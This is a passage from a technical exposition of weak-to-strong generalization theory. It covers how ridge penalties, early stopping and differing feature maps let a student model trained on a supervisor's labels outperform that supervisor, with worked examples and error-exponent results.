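For any better supervisor, the student starts with a loss and must offset it by shrinking noise in the directions where it has data. A very small penalty shrinks the noise too little to offset the loss, and a very large one removes too much of the target, so the student gains only for penalties between a lower and an upper limit. If the supervisor is only slightly under-regularized, there is too little noise to remove, and no penalty produces a gain.

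The second set of simulations by Moniri and Hassani used this kind of student, with 416 inputs, a supervisor with 2,000 labels, and noise with σ = 2. The tuned λ_t for these settings is 1. The formulas give an error of 0.701 for a supervisor with λ_t = 0.3 and 0.751 for its student without a penalty. With λ_s = 0.25, the student's error falls to 0.682, close to its minimum. The student outperforms the supervisor for any λ_s between about 0.05 and 0.78. With unlimited inputs, the best student of the same supervisor would have an error of 0.540.

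How under-regularized does the supervisor have to be? The formula for the difference implies that some penalty produces a gain exactly when

(σ²γ_t − λ_t) / √((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) > 1 / (4γ_s − 1 − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s))

The left side measures how far the supervisor overshoots. It is the average sum of the supervisor's squared coefficients divided by the average sum of their products with the true coefficients, minus 1, and it is zero for a tuned supervisor. The right side depends only on the student's sample. It is 1/3 for a student with barely fewer inputs than dimensions and approaches 1 as the student's inputs become scarce. The left side exceeds 1 exactly when the supervisor is worse than predicting zero, so almost all the supervisors that a student with very few inputs can outperform are worse than predicting zero. If the two sides are equal, the student can at best match the supervisor,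 and only at λ_s = γ_s − 1.

In the simulations with 416 inputs, the right side is 0.544, so the student can gain only if λ_t is below about 0.33, a third of its tuned value. Supervisors with λ_t between 0.33 and 1 are under-regularized, but this student cannot outperform them. The extra noise in these simulations was also necessary, because with σ = 1 the left side would be at most 0.33 and no choice of penalties would produce a gain.

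The condition appears differently in Moniri and Hassani's theorem, where two signs are reversed. In the notation above, the printed version is

(λ_t − σ²γ_t) / √((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) > 1 / (1 − 4γ_s − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s))

The inequality should point the other way, and the sign before the last square root should be a plus. The published NeurIPS version has the same two errors in the theorem. The proof in its appendix has both signs right but omits the factor of 4 before that square root.

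The case of an unpenalized supervisor in the second set of simulations confirms that the printed condition is wrong. The supervisor's error is 1.33. A student with an enormous penalty predicts almost zero everywhere and has an error of about 1, so it outperforms the supervisor. But the printed condition rules out any gain, because its left side is −1.33 and its right side is −0.17. The mistake affects only this condition. The corrected version follows from the formula for the difference in error, which agrees with the simulations.

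### Equal penalties compound

In the worked example, a student gains with a penalty five times its supervisor's (0.53 compared with 0.1). It also gains with the same penalty, and with a smaller one (0.18 compared with 0.3). So the difference between λ_s and λ_t does not determine whether the student gains. The student's shrinkage compounds with its supervisor's, so the student gains if the supervisor's shrinkage was too weak for the supervisor's data, as long as the student's added shrinkage does not overdo the correction.

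If both models in this example have the same penalty, the student gains when that penalty is below 1/3, two thirds of the tuned value of 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the supervisor is still under-regularized, but a second round of regularization at the same strength is too much. A student with a smaller penalty could still gain.

Dang and colleagues prove a related result in the same proportional limit for inputs that need not be isotropic. The supervisor and student have equal penalties and equally many inputs from the same distribution. A small step from the supervisor's predictions towards the student's lowers the error exactly when a slightly larger λ_t would have lowered the supervisor's error, although a full step can overshoot.

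Shrinkage compounds in self-distillation, where a model is retrained on its own predictions for the same inputs. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of self-distillation. In each round, the new model is the function with the smallest regularization term, for instance the smoothest, among those that fit the current labels to within a fixed error tolerance. This is equivalent to ridge regression with some penalty c, which multiplies the labels' component along each direction k by e_k/(e_k + c). These factors multiply across rounds, and c grows because the labels shrink while the tolerance stays the same.

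Several mild rounds of shrinking come closer than a single large penalty to selecting the strong directions and deleting the weak ones. If the penalty is held at 0.1 for simplicity, one round keeps 91% of a direction with variance 1 and 50% of a direction with variance 0.1. Four rounds keep 68% of the first and 6% of the second. A single round would need a penalty of 1.5 to reduce the second direction as much, and it would then keep 40% of the first. Mobahi and colleagues describe the effect of repeated rounds as a progressive limit on the number of basis functions that the model can use.

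A few rounds of self-distillation can reduce overfitting, but further rounds cause underfitting, as their theory predicts. When they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation improved the curve at first and then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed to zero after four fits. They also repeatedly self-distilled neural networks that classify images. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images first rose and then declined.

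The student in weak-to-strong generalization receives fresh inputs, so its penalty acts differently than it would on the supervisor's own training inputs. Suppose an unpenalized supervisor labels its own training inputs and a student fits these labels with λ_s = 0.5. The part of the true labels that an unpenalized regression leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every feature in the sample, so removing it doesn't affect a later ridge fit. The student therefore ends up with exactly the coefficients that the supervisor would have had with λ_t = 0.5. In the worked example, its error would be the tuned supervisor's 0.414, whereas the best student with unlimited fresh inputs reaches only 0.500. The error is lower on the supervisor's own inputs because the student's penalty acts most strongly in the directions where that sample had little variance, which is where the supervisor's noise is.

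Many self-distillation methods also give the student the true labels. Dang (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, studied students trained on a mixture of true labels and the supervisor's predictions. With the best mixing weight, the student outperforms its supervisor at every penalty λ where a small change in λ would alter the supervisor's error. The best weight is negative for an over-regularized supervisor, so the student again has to move away from the second round of shrinkage.

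### Error exponents with random features

With isotropic inputs, a student with plenty of data shrinks every direction equally. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* studies the more realistic case in which some directions vary much more than others. The student and supervisor both use random features, which are fixed functions of the input with randomly drawn weights.

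The paper examines how fast each model's error falls as the supervisor's number of true labels, n_t, grows. If the error is proportional to n_t^(−a), then a is the error exponent, and a larger exponent means a faster decline. If the student's exponent is larger than its supervisor's, its advantage grows with n_t. Earlier work on ridgeless linear regression found gains but no improvement in the exponent.

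In the paper's model, the k-th direction has variance k^(−α) and contributes k^(−(1+2αr)) to the mean square of the target. A larger α makes the weak directions weaker, and a larger r concentrates the target in the strong ones. We take α = 2 and r = 1/2, so the variances are k^(−2) and the contributions k^(−3), and assume both models have so many features that only the penalties and sample sizes matter.

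A ridge penalty λ roughly separates the directions with variance above λ, which the model learns, from those below, which it mostly ignores. A supervisor that learns the first K directions also fits noise in each of them, which adds about σ²K/n_t to its error. It misses the rest of the target, which adds about 1/K². These two errors balance when K is about n_t^(1/3), and the total is then about n_t^(−2/3). The tuned supervisor's exponent is therefore 2/3. With a million labels, leaving out constant factors, it has a penalty of 0.0001, learns 100 directions and has an error of 0.0001. (The paper adds its penalty to the total squared error. The penalties here apply to the average, as elsewhere.)

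Now suppose the supervisor's penalty is only n_t^(−4/3), or 0.00000001 with a million labels. The supervisor learns 10,000 directions, and the noise in them gives it an error of about 0.01, with an exponent of 1/3. A student with a penalty of 0.0001 and more than 10,000 inputs keeps the first 100 directions and removes most of the noise in the other 9,900. Its error is about 0.0001, with an exponent of 2/3. If the supervisor gets a thousand times as many labels and both penalties are adjusted accordingly, the supervisor's error falls by a factor of 10 and the student's by a factor of 100.

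The student's exponent is better than the supervisor's for any student penalty that scales between n_t^(−1/3) and n_t^(−4/3), so the penalty doesn't have to be exactly right. At the upper end, the student learns so few directions that it misses too much of the target. At the lower end, it keeps as many directions as its supervisor and all the noise in them.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* reaches four main conclusions. The first is that no student has a better exponent than an optimally tuned supervisor. For r up to 1, the best exponent for both is

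2αr / (1 + 2αr)

which is 2/3 in the example. This is the counterpart of the result for tuned supervisors with isotropic inputs, but it is weaker. Exponents ignore constant factors, so a student that always had 10% less error than its tuned supervisor would not violate it.

Second, if the supervisor is not optimal and most of its error is variance, a student with a suitable penalty and number of features always achieves a better exponent. The example above is one such case. When both models have very many features, the student can improve the exponent only in this way, and only if the supervisor's penalty is too small. If the supervisor is over-regularized, the student again cannot improve the exponent.

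Third, the student can reach the best possible exponent even if its supervisor's error does not decline at all as labels are added. This happens when the supervisor is penalized so little that it fits about as many directions as it has labels, so more labels only lead it to fit more noise. A suitably penalized student with enough inputs still discards the weak directions, and for r up to 1 its error declines at the minimax rate, the fastest that any method can guarantee for targets of this kind.

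In simulations with 20,000 dimensions and 25 runs per setting, a supervisor's error stayed level as its labels increased, while a tuned student's error fell at the minimax rate. When the supervisor was optimally regularized, no student improved on its rate. The simulations are useful evidence because the theoretical exponents come from an approximate formula for the student's error, and that formula is proven accurate in only some cases. In others, the proven bound on the approximation error can be larger than the student's error itself.

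The fourth conclusion is that a student can sometimes also improve on the exponent of a supervisor whose error is mostly bias, even if the true labels contain no noise. This requires a supervisor with a limited number of features, a student with more features, and a target with r above 1/2. A supervisor with few random features can't represent the target exactly, and its approximation contains random errors that depend on which features it drew. More labels don't remove these errors, but a student with its own, larger set of features can suppress part of them by shrinking its coefficients, much as it suppresses label noise. In the simulations with noiseless labels, two of three students improved on their supervisor's exponent.

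More features do not always help, however. The paper also considers a student with unlimited inputs. Its penalty is added to the total squared error, so the penalty matters less as the number of inputs grows, and eventually only the number of features limits how many directions the student can learn. The student can then improve the exponent only by reducing variance, which requires having fewer features than its supervisor.

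## How can a shorter training time produce a gain?

In the ridge examples, most of the supervisor's error came from noise in its labels. But even a supervisor with unlimited noise-free labels can make errors if it has too few features. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student can remove much of this second kind of error by stopping its training early. They also proved a limit on the gain that holds whatever features the student has.

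### A supervisor with too few features

Both models in the theorems are two-layer networks whose first layer computes random features. Each first-layer unit applies a fixed activation function to a randomly weighted sum of the inputs, and training changes only the second layer's coefficients.

The supervisor has a limited number of random units, M. Its coefficients give the lowest error those units allow over the whole input distribution, as if it had trained on unlimited noise-free labels. The student has many more units of the same kind, and the theory treats their number as infinite. It starts with every coefficient at zero, trains on unlimited inputs labeled by the supervisor, and stops at a chosen time.

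The best-in-the-span proof doesn't apply to the student because it has extra units. But a student trained to convergence would still copy its supervisor, so any gain in this setting depends on early stopping.

A small example shows why even a perfectly trained supervisor makes errors that a student can remove. Take two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 0.01, and let the target be x₁. The supervisor has a single unit, which outputs 3x₁ + 10x₂, and training can only scale this output. The best multiplier is 0.3, which gives the prediction 0.9x₁ + 3x₂. A larger multiplier would bring the first coefficient closer to 1 but would also add more of x₂. The supervisor's error is 0.1² · 1 + 3² · 0.01 = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and nine tenths of it comes from x₂, which is irrelevant to the target.

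### Stopping between two time scales

The student has x₁ and x₂ as separate features. The early-stopping factor is 1 − exp(−e_k·t), so learning a coefficient takes a time of roughly 1/e_k, which is 1 for x₁ and 100 for x₂.

| Training time | Share of the x₁ coefficient learned | Share of the x₂ coefficient learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.0115 |
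| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.099 |

At time 5, the student has learned almost all of the first coefficient and very little of the second, and its error is about a ninth of the supervisor's. The student's error is lowest, at 0.0106, when training stops at about time 7.3. By time 500, the student has copied nearly all of the supervisor's mistake and the gain is almost gone.

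The student outperforms its supervisor at any stopping time after about 1.4. In this example, stopping too early does more harm than stopping too late. A student that stops at time 1 has almost twice its supervisor's error, while the error of a student that trains for too long only rises back to the supervisor's 0.1.

No stopping time brings the student's error below 0.01. The supervisor's coefficient on x₁ is 0.9. The student's coefficient starts at zero and moves towards 0.9, so it never gets closer to 1 than the supervisor's, and all of the gain comes from x₂.

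A ridge student does worse here because its cutoff is less sharp. Its best penalty, about 0.03, gives an error of 0.021, twice that of the best early-stopped student.

The gain disappears if the two inputs have equal variance. Suppose x₂ also has variance 1 and the supervisor predicts 0.9x₁ + 0.3x₂, so that its error is still 0.1. An early-stopped student now multiplies both coefficients by the same factor s, and its error is

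0.1 + 0.9·(1 − s)²

The student's error is lowest at s = 1, where the student is a copy of the supervisor. The supervisor has already chosen the best multiple of its only unit, so scaling its whole prediction down can only increase the error.

Early stopping works here because the target lies in a high-variance direction and most of the supervisor's error lies in a low-variance one. If the target depended on the input with the lower variance instead, the student would learn the supervisor's mistake faster than the target, and its error would be above 0.1 at every stopping time.

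### Random features with many weak inputs

In the simpler of Medvedev and colleagues' two models, the activation is linear, so each unit outputs a random weighted sum of the inputs. The target depends on k strong inputs with variance 1, but not on the M^(3/2) weak inputs with variance 1/M.

If M = 100, there are 1,000 weak inputs, each with variance 0.01. Every unit contains a random mixture of all of them, and 100 coefficients are too few to cancel 1,000 inputs. With one strong input, the supervisor's error is about 0.08, and more than 90% of it comes from the weak inputs. Because the weak inputs all have the same variance, together they behave like x₂ in the example. A student that stops training at time 7 has an error of about 0.007. If M = 10,000, the supervisor's error is about 0.01 and the student's can be as low as 0.0001.

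As the number of supervisor units, M, grows, the supervisor's error falls roughly as 1/√M and the student's as 1/M, so the student's error is roughly the square of the supervisor's. The theorem proves this up to logarithmic factors, provided that the stopping time is proportional to log M and the number of weak inputs exceeds a constant times k³. The result holds with high probability over the random draw of the supervisor's units. In simulations with 16 to 4,096 supervisor units and 1, 10 or 100 strong inputs, the ratio of the student's lowest error to the square of the supervisor's error approached 1 as M grew.

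A more general theorem covers any supervisor that is the best in its span, whether or not its features are random. Let e₁ be the lowest variance among the directions that the target uses and e₂ the highest variance among the rest. Let κ be the share of the supervisor's error that is certain to lie in those other directions. If the target has a mean square of 1, then at stopping time T

student's error ≤ [1 − (1 − e₂²T²)·κ] · supervisor's error + exp(−e₁T)/(2 − exp(−e₁T))

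The last term accounts for the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks as T grows. The term e₂²T² accounts for the mistakes that the student has started to copy, and it grows with T. Both terms can be small at once only if e₂ is much smaller than e₁. In the two-input example, κ is 0.9, and at T = 5 the bound is 0.0136 and the actual error is 0.0115.

### Networks with ReLU units

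The second model uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and is common in practice. The inputs have d dimensions and are spread uniformly over a sphere. The uncorrelated directions of the feature map are then polynomials called spherical harmonics, which can be constant, linear, quadratic or of higher degree. ReLU features contain no harmonics of odd degree above 1, and all harmonics of the same degree have the same variance. This variance drops sharply with each remaining degree when d is large, so the student learns simple functions long before complicated ones.

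Medvedev and colleagues consider a target made of even harmonics up to degree k, with or without a linear part. If the number of supervisor units M is at least of order d^(2k), stopping the student's training at a suitable time makes its error smaller than the supervisor's by a factor of about √M, up to logarithmic factors. The ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's therefore goes to zero as M grows, and the PGR goes to 1.

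Expressing this as an exponent also requires knowing how fast the supervisor's error falls. By the theorem, it falls no faster than M^(−1.02) when d is above 200. The factor 1/√M is then at most about the supervisor's error to the power 0.49, and multiplying it by the supervisor's error gives an exponent of 1.49. The exponent gets closer to 1.5 as d increases.

This last step assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that replacing the harmonics with normally distributed variables of the same variances would not change the errors. Researchers have checked this assumption numerically in several settings but have not proved it for this one. The result that the ratio goes to zero does not depend on it.

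The simulation used d = 32, a linear target, a student with 16,384 units and supervisors with 16 to 256 units. At well-chosen stopping times, the student's error was clearly below the supervisor's, and the ratio between the two errors was lower for larger supervisors. With longer training the gain shrank, and at convergence the student's error matched its supervisor's.

Across the five supervisor sizes, the student's lowest error was close to 1.18 times the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.85. A supervisor error of 0.2 gives a student error of 0.06. The fitted exponent was 1.90 for d = 64 and 1.55 for d = 16. Medvedev and colleagues suspect that even 16,384 units were too few for the student at d = 16, because halving the student's width made the most difference where the supervisor's error was small. They expect the true exponent for ReLU networks to be 2.

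The supervisors in this simulation were much smaller than the theorem requires for most targets, since d^(2k) is about a million when d = 32 and k = 2. The simulation therefore shows that gains also occur at sizes where the theorem does not guarantee them. Medvedev and colleagues attribute the gain to the student's size, a claim we discuss later.

### How large can the gain be?

The highest possible exponent in this setting is 2, and the same limit applies to a much wider class of models. The proof uses shrinkage optimality. A prediction is shrinkage-optimal if multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 cannot bring it closer to the function the model trained on. This is true exactly when the prediction's mean square is no larger than its average product with that function.

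A supervisor that is the best in its span is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the target, because its span contains every scaled-down copy of its prediction. An early-stopped student that starts from zero is shrinkage-optimal with respect to its supervisor, for any features and stopping time. Its factors s_k lie between 0 and 1, so s_k² is never larger than s_k. The student's mean square, the sum of e_k·s_k²·t_k², therefore cannot exceed its average product with the supervisor's prediction, the sum of e_k·s_k·t_k². The same reasoning applies to a ridge student with unlimited inputs. The property also holds for students with any other convex penalty that is lowest at zero.

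Let the target f have a mean square of 1, let g be the supervisor's prediction and h the student's, and write L for the supervisor's error and P for the mean square of g. Because the student is shrinkage-optimal, the mean of h² is at most the mean of h·g. Adding P/4 to both sides and rearranging gives

mean of (h − g/2)² ≤ P/4

In the geometric picture used earlier for the misfit, the student therefore lies within a distance √P/2 of the point g/2, which is halfway between zero and the supervisor. Expanding the square for the target in the same way gives

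mean of (f − g/2)² = (1 + L)/2 − P/4

The student's distance from the target must therefore be at least

√((1 + L)/2 − P/4) − √P/2

For a given L, this gets smaller as P grows. But the supervisor is shrinkage-optimal too, which means that P is at most 1 − L. Putting in this value and squaring gives the limit:

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

The right side is never below ¾L², and for small L it is close to L². The limit leaves plenty of room for improvement when the supervisor is good and very little when it is poor:

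| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Lowest possible error after any chain of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

This holds even if the student's only feature is the target itself. If the supervisor has an error of 0.9 and is the best predictor in its span, the average product of its predictions with the target is only 0.1. The student therefore learns a coefficient of 0.1 instead of the correct value of 1, and its error is 0.81.

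The best feature for the student differs slightly from the target. In the two-input example, a student that uses only x₁ and trains to convergence has an error of 0.01. A student whose only feature is x₁ + 0.28x₂ has an error of 0.0092, the lowest the limit allows. This feature captures slightly more of the supervisor's prediction, which raises the student's coefficient on x₁ from 0.90 to 0.91.

The last column of the table covers a chain in which the first student labels data for a second, the second for a third, and so on. The limit for a single student does not carry over to the chain, because a student that is shrinkage-optimal with respect to its own supervisor may not be shrinkage-optimal with respect to the first supervisor. But no student's mean square is larger than that of the model before it. Every student therefore has a mean square of at most 1 − L, so its error is at least (1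 − √(1 − L))². This is at least L²/4, so a longer chain cannot improve the exponent.

### Supervisors and students outside the limit

The limit does not apply to an unpenalized supervisor trained on noisy labels, because such a supervisor overshoots the target and so is shrinkage-optimal only with respect to its labels. For a supervisor with an error of 1, the limit would rule out any gain, yet the best student of such a supervisor in the earlier ridge example had an error of 0.5. The limit also implies that a student's error can approach zero only if its supervisor's does. Some students in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* have errors that fall while their supervisor's stays level, and they are exempt for the same reason.

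A student that starts from pretrained coefficients can also do better than the limit. Suppose the student in the two-input example starts with a coefficient of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. If it stops at time 0.1, its error is below 0.0001, about a hundredth of the lowest error that a student starting from zero can reach. Further training moves it towards the supervisor and increases its error. In this extreme case, the student was more accurate than its supervisor before it received any labels, and the supervisor contributed nothing to the gain.

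Whether the limit applies depends on where the student's coefficients start. Medvedev and colleagues point out that a student with pretrained features is still subject to the limit if its coefficients start at zero, as they can in a linear probe. The limit does not apply to a student whose penalty pulls its coefficients towards pretrained values rather than towards zero. Pretrained features make some directions easier to learn, but unlike pretrained coefficients, they do not favor one particular function.

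### Which stopping times give a quadratic gain?

For ReLU networks, a gap remained between the proven exponent of 1.49 and the highest possible exponent of 2. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) closed it for targets made of harmonics of a single degree. The paper uses the same training procedure but lets the supervisor's size M grow with the input dimension d, as M = d^α. There are about d^k harmonics of degree k, so the supervisor can learn harmonics of degree below α but not above it.

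Their formulas split the student's error into squared bias and variance, where the variance now comes from the random draw of the supervisor's units. In a direction with variance e, the supervisor's coefficient is on average a fraction e/(e + ν) of the true one. Here ν acts like a ridge penalty, although no explicit penalty is applied. Directions with variance below ν are beyond the supervisor's capacity, and ν falls as the supervisor gets more units.

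For a target of a single degree, the supervisor's error L equals the missing fraction, ν/(e + ν). Of this error, L² is squared bias and the remaining L − L² is variance (0.01 and 0.09 in the two-input example). As the student trains, its squared bias falls towards L² and its variance rises from zero towards L − L². If training stops when the bias has almost finished falling and the variance has barely begun to rise, the student's error is close to L². Oliveira and Paquette show that, for random features of any kind and any target, the student's error in these formulas is never below L².

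The student needs a time of about d^(k+1), apart from logarithms, to learn harmonics of degree k. Suppose that the target has degree 2 and the supervisor has d⁵ units, so that the supervisor's error L is of order d^(−3). The result then depends on the highest degree that the student has time to learn:

| Highest degree learned | Training time | Student's error | In terms of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | does not fall with d | far above L |
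| 2 | d³ | d^(−6) | L² |
| 4 | d⁵ | d^(−5) | L^(5/3) |
| 6 | d⁷ | d^(−3) | same order as L |

In general, let the target have degree k, with k below α, and let γ be the highest degree that the student learns. The gain is quadratic for γ from k up to (α + k)/2. Between (α + k)/2 and α, the student still gains, but the exponent drops to between 1 and 2 because the student starts to copy the supervisor's variance. From α onwards, it copies so much of this variance that its error is of the same order as the supervisor's. If k is α or more, the supervisor can't learn the target, and neither model's error falls with d at any of these stopping times.

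The range of good stopping times is wide when the supervisor is large. If the supervisor has d⁹ units and the target has degree 2, the gain is quadratic whether the student stops after learning degree 2 or degree 4, although learning degree 4 takes about d² times as long. Oliveira and Paquette prove that other activations, including the smooth tanh and sigmoid functions, give the same quadratic gain for targets whose degree the activation can represent.

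These results are more favorable than the earlier bound for ReLU networks, which guarantees a gain only when α is more than twice the target's degree, but they rest on more assumptions. The formulas are approximations for large d, and applying them to ReLU networks requires Gaussian universality for both models. In simulations with a degree-2 target, d³ supervisor units and d between 8 and 28, the errors closely followed the formulas. The earlier bound applies directly to the random networks and also covers a fixed d with a growing number of units, which the new analysis does not.

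Most targets mix several degrees, and one stopping time may not suit them all. Suppose the supervisor again has d⁵ units, but the degree-2 target now also has a small degree-4 part with a mean square of about d^(−5). If the student stops at time d³, it does not learn the degree-4 part, which leaves an error of order d^(−5). If it continues to time d⁵, it learns this part but also copies an error of order d^(−5) from the supervisor. No other stopping time gives a better exponent, so the best possible error is of order L^(5/3) rather than L², even though each part alone would allow a quadratic gain.

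The student still improves on the supervisor's exponent in this example because the supervisor can learn both parts of the target. For any such target, a student improves the exponent if it stops after learning the target's highest degree and before reaching the limit of the supervisor's capacity. But if the supervisor has only d³ units and the degree-4 part has a mean square of about 1/d, the supervisor misses almost all of that part, and its error is of order 1/d. Its labels contain too little of the degree-4 part for a student to learn it, so even the best stopping time reduces the error by no more than a constant factor.

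## How can a different feature map produce a gain?

A ridge penalty or a short training time shrinks the low-variance directions most, whether or not the target uses them. A different feature map changes which directions have low variance. If the student's map stretches the directions that the target uses, the student can keep those and remove most of the rest. The student can then outperform the supervisor even when the supervisor has the best possible ridge penalty.

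### Penalizing some directions less than others

Moniri and Hassani study this case with weighted ridge regression. The supervisor uses ordinary ridge regression, but the student picks the coefficients β that minimize the average squared error plus

λ_s · ‖Γ⁻¹β‖²

where Γ is a fixed matrix. If Γ is diagonal with entries g_k, the penalty on the k-th coefficient is λ_s·β_k²/g_k², so a larger g_k makes a direction cheaper to use.

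This is equivalent to an ordinary ridge penalty with a different feature map. To see why, write β as Γα and treat α as the unknown. The penalty becomes λ_s·‖α‖², and the student's prediction becomes a weighted sum of the transformed inputs Γx, with α as the weights. With plentiful inputs, the student's spectral filter is

s_k = e_k/(e_k + λ_s/g_k²)

In this model, Γ represents what the student learned in pretraining. Earlier theoretical work found that training a neural network can add a few informative directions to first-layer weights that otherwise look random. Moniri and Hassani use a simple version with a single learned direction β̂ of length 1:

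Γ = I + d·β̂β̂ᵀ

This matrix stretches inputs along β̂ by a factor of d + 1 and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. In 500 dimensions, the penalty along β̂ is about 250,000 times weaker than elsewhere, so the student hardly shrinks its coefficients in that direction. The alignment ζ measures the quality of the pretraining. It is the absolute cosine of the angle between β̂ and the target's coefficients, which is 0 if the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line.

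Their theorem gives the student's error minus the supervisor's as

Δ − ζ²·Δ_Γ

where Δ is the difference for a plain ridge student. Let a = 1 − λ_t·m_t1, the average fraction of the target that the supervisor has learned. The new term is then

Δ_Γ = λ_s·a·[2(1 − a)·m_s1 + λ_s·a·m_s2]

Every factor is positive or zero, so the learned direction never makes the student worse than a plain ridge student with the same penalty. This holds even if β̂ is useless, because it exempts only one of the d directions from the penalty.

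A useful β̂ helps because the supervisor's coefficient along it is too small but almost free of noise. The supervisor's noise is spread over all d directions, so very little of it lies along any one. A plain ridge student would shrink this coefficient further, along with all the others. The weighted student doesn't shrink it and so can use a much larger penalty on the other directions.

### Outperforming a tuned supervisor

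Moniri and Hassani tested the theorem with an optimally tuned supervisor. They used 500 dimensions, 2,000 inputs for each model and σ = 1, so the tuned λ_t was 0.25. They ran one simulation per setting for four values of ζ. The student's errors closely followed the predicted curves. According to the formulas, the supervisor's excess error is 0.236. The last column below shows how well the supervisor could have done with the student's Γ and a tuned penalty.

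| Alignment ζ | Best λ_s | Best student's error | Tuned supervisor with the student's Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (a copy) | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| 0.98 | 6.5 | 0.089 | 0.034 |

For any positive ζ, the formula implies that the student outperforms its supervisor when λ_s is small enough, for the same reason as with an under-regularized supervisor. But with ζ = 0.1, the largest possible gain is about three millionths, which would be invisible on a graph. According to the paper, the student never outperforms its supervisor for small ζ, but the formula implies this strictly only for ζ = 0.

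These gains are consistent with the proof that no student can outperform a supervisor whose prediction is the posterior mean, because the proof assumes the student has no further information about the target, and Γ provides such information. A supervisor that knew β̂ would calculate a different posterior mean by leaving β̂ unpenalized and using a penalty of σ²γ_t/(1 − ζ²) in all other directions, which gives the errors in the last column. No student with the same Γ could outperform that supervisor.

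The last column also shows how much the student loses by learning from predictions. With ζ = 0.98, its error is more than twice what the same features could achieve with the supervisor's true labels. If β̂ had the right sign and length, its error would be only 1 − ζ², or 0.04, without further training. The student gets the sign and length from the supervisor, whose coefficient along β̂ is about 24% too small.

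A student with a well-aligned Γ can also outperform an over-regularized supervisor, which a plain ridge student can never do. The supervisor's coefficients are too small overall, but they still contain noise outside the direction of β̂, which the student can remove. Moniri and Hassani found such gains in simulations, with ζ = 0.8 when the student had more inputs than dimensions and ζ = 0.88 when it had fewer.

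### Features the student doesn't share

A feature map can also help by leaving directions out. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) analyzes students and supervisors that both train without a penalty, so all of the student's gain comes from differences between the two feature maps and from the number of inputs.

Each feature map has an intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its features vary. This is d_t for the supervisor and d_s for the student. The overlap between the two maps, d_o, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between their feature subspaces. If each feature is either common to both models or unrelated to the other model's features, d_o is the number of common features.

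Suppose the features are normally distributed, and both maps can express the target almost exactly. Most of the error is then variance from the supervisor's noisy labels. With n_t true labels, the supervisor's variance is

σ²·d_t/(n_t − d_t − 1)

and with n_s inputs labeled by the supervisor, the student's variance is

σ²/(n_t − d_t − 1) · [d_o + (d_s/n_s)·(d_t − d_o)]

The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the overlap. More inputs don't help there, because the supervisor makes the same mistake on every input and the student's features can reproduce it. Outside the overlap, the supervisor's mistakes depend on features the student doesn't have. To the student, they look like random label noise. A regression with d_s coefficients and n_s examples absorbs only a fraction d_s/n_s of such noise, and this fraction goes to zero as n_s grows. (Dong and colleagues measure error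 on the student's own inputs. On fresh inputs, the fraction is slightly larger.)

For example, let the supervisor have dimension 100 and the student dimension 20, with an overlap of 10. The supervisor trains on 1,000 true labels and labels 2,000 inputs for the student. The supervisor's variance is 100σ²/899, or 0.111σ². The student inherits the variance of 10 directions in full and 1% of the variance of the other 90:

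(10 + 0.01·90)·σ²/899 = 10.9σ²/899 = 0.012σ²

This is about a ninth of the supervisor's variance. If the two feature maps are equal, d_t, d_s and d_o are all 100. The second term disappears, the student's variance is 100σ²/899, and there is no gain.

Other students of the same supervisor show what matters:

| Student's dimension | Overlap | Student's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.012σ² |
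| 20 | 20 | 0.023σ² |
| 300 | 10 | 0.026σ² |
| 100 | 100 | 0.111σ² |
| 300 | 100 | 0.111σ² |

The student has lower variance than its supervisor whenever it lacks some of the supervisor's features and has more inputs than dimensions, even if its dimension is as high or higher. A student whose 300 features include all of the supervisor's features gains nothing.

Dong and colleagues also compare the student with the same model trained directly on the supervisor's 1,000 true labels. In the example, direct training has a variance of 20σ²/979, or about 0.020σ². This is higher than the variance of the student with an overlap of 10 but lower than that of the student with an overlap of 20. The student with an overlap of 10 does better than direct training because the supervisor doesn't use 10 of the student's features. The supervisor's labels therefore keep the student's coefficients on those features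 close to zero, whereas direct training uses the features to fit noise in the true labels.

### How much of the target must the models share?

For both models to express the target almost exactly, nearly all of the target must lie in the overlap. In the example, the 90 features that the student lacks must therefore be nearly useless for the task, and the student gains by avoiding the noise they would add.

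Dong and colleagues illustrate how two models can have little overlap with the example of identifying a car's brand from its logo or from its overall design. But in their linear model, two feature sets with no overlap can't both predict the same target well. A feature map's approximation error is the lowest error that any weighted sum of its features can have. If the overlap is zero, the mean square of the target cannot exceed the sum of the two approximation errors.

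A student with a slightly worse feature map can still outperform its supervisor. The paper proves that the student's bias exceeds its supervisor's by at most the student's approximation error. In the example, the student is therefore certain to do better if this error is below 0.099σ², the difference between the supervisor's variance and the student's. The guarantee is weak when there is little label noise, because there is little variance to remove.

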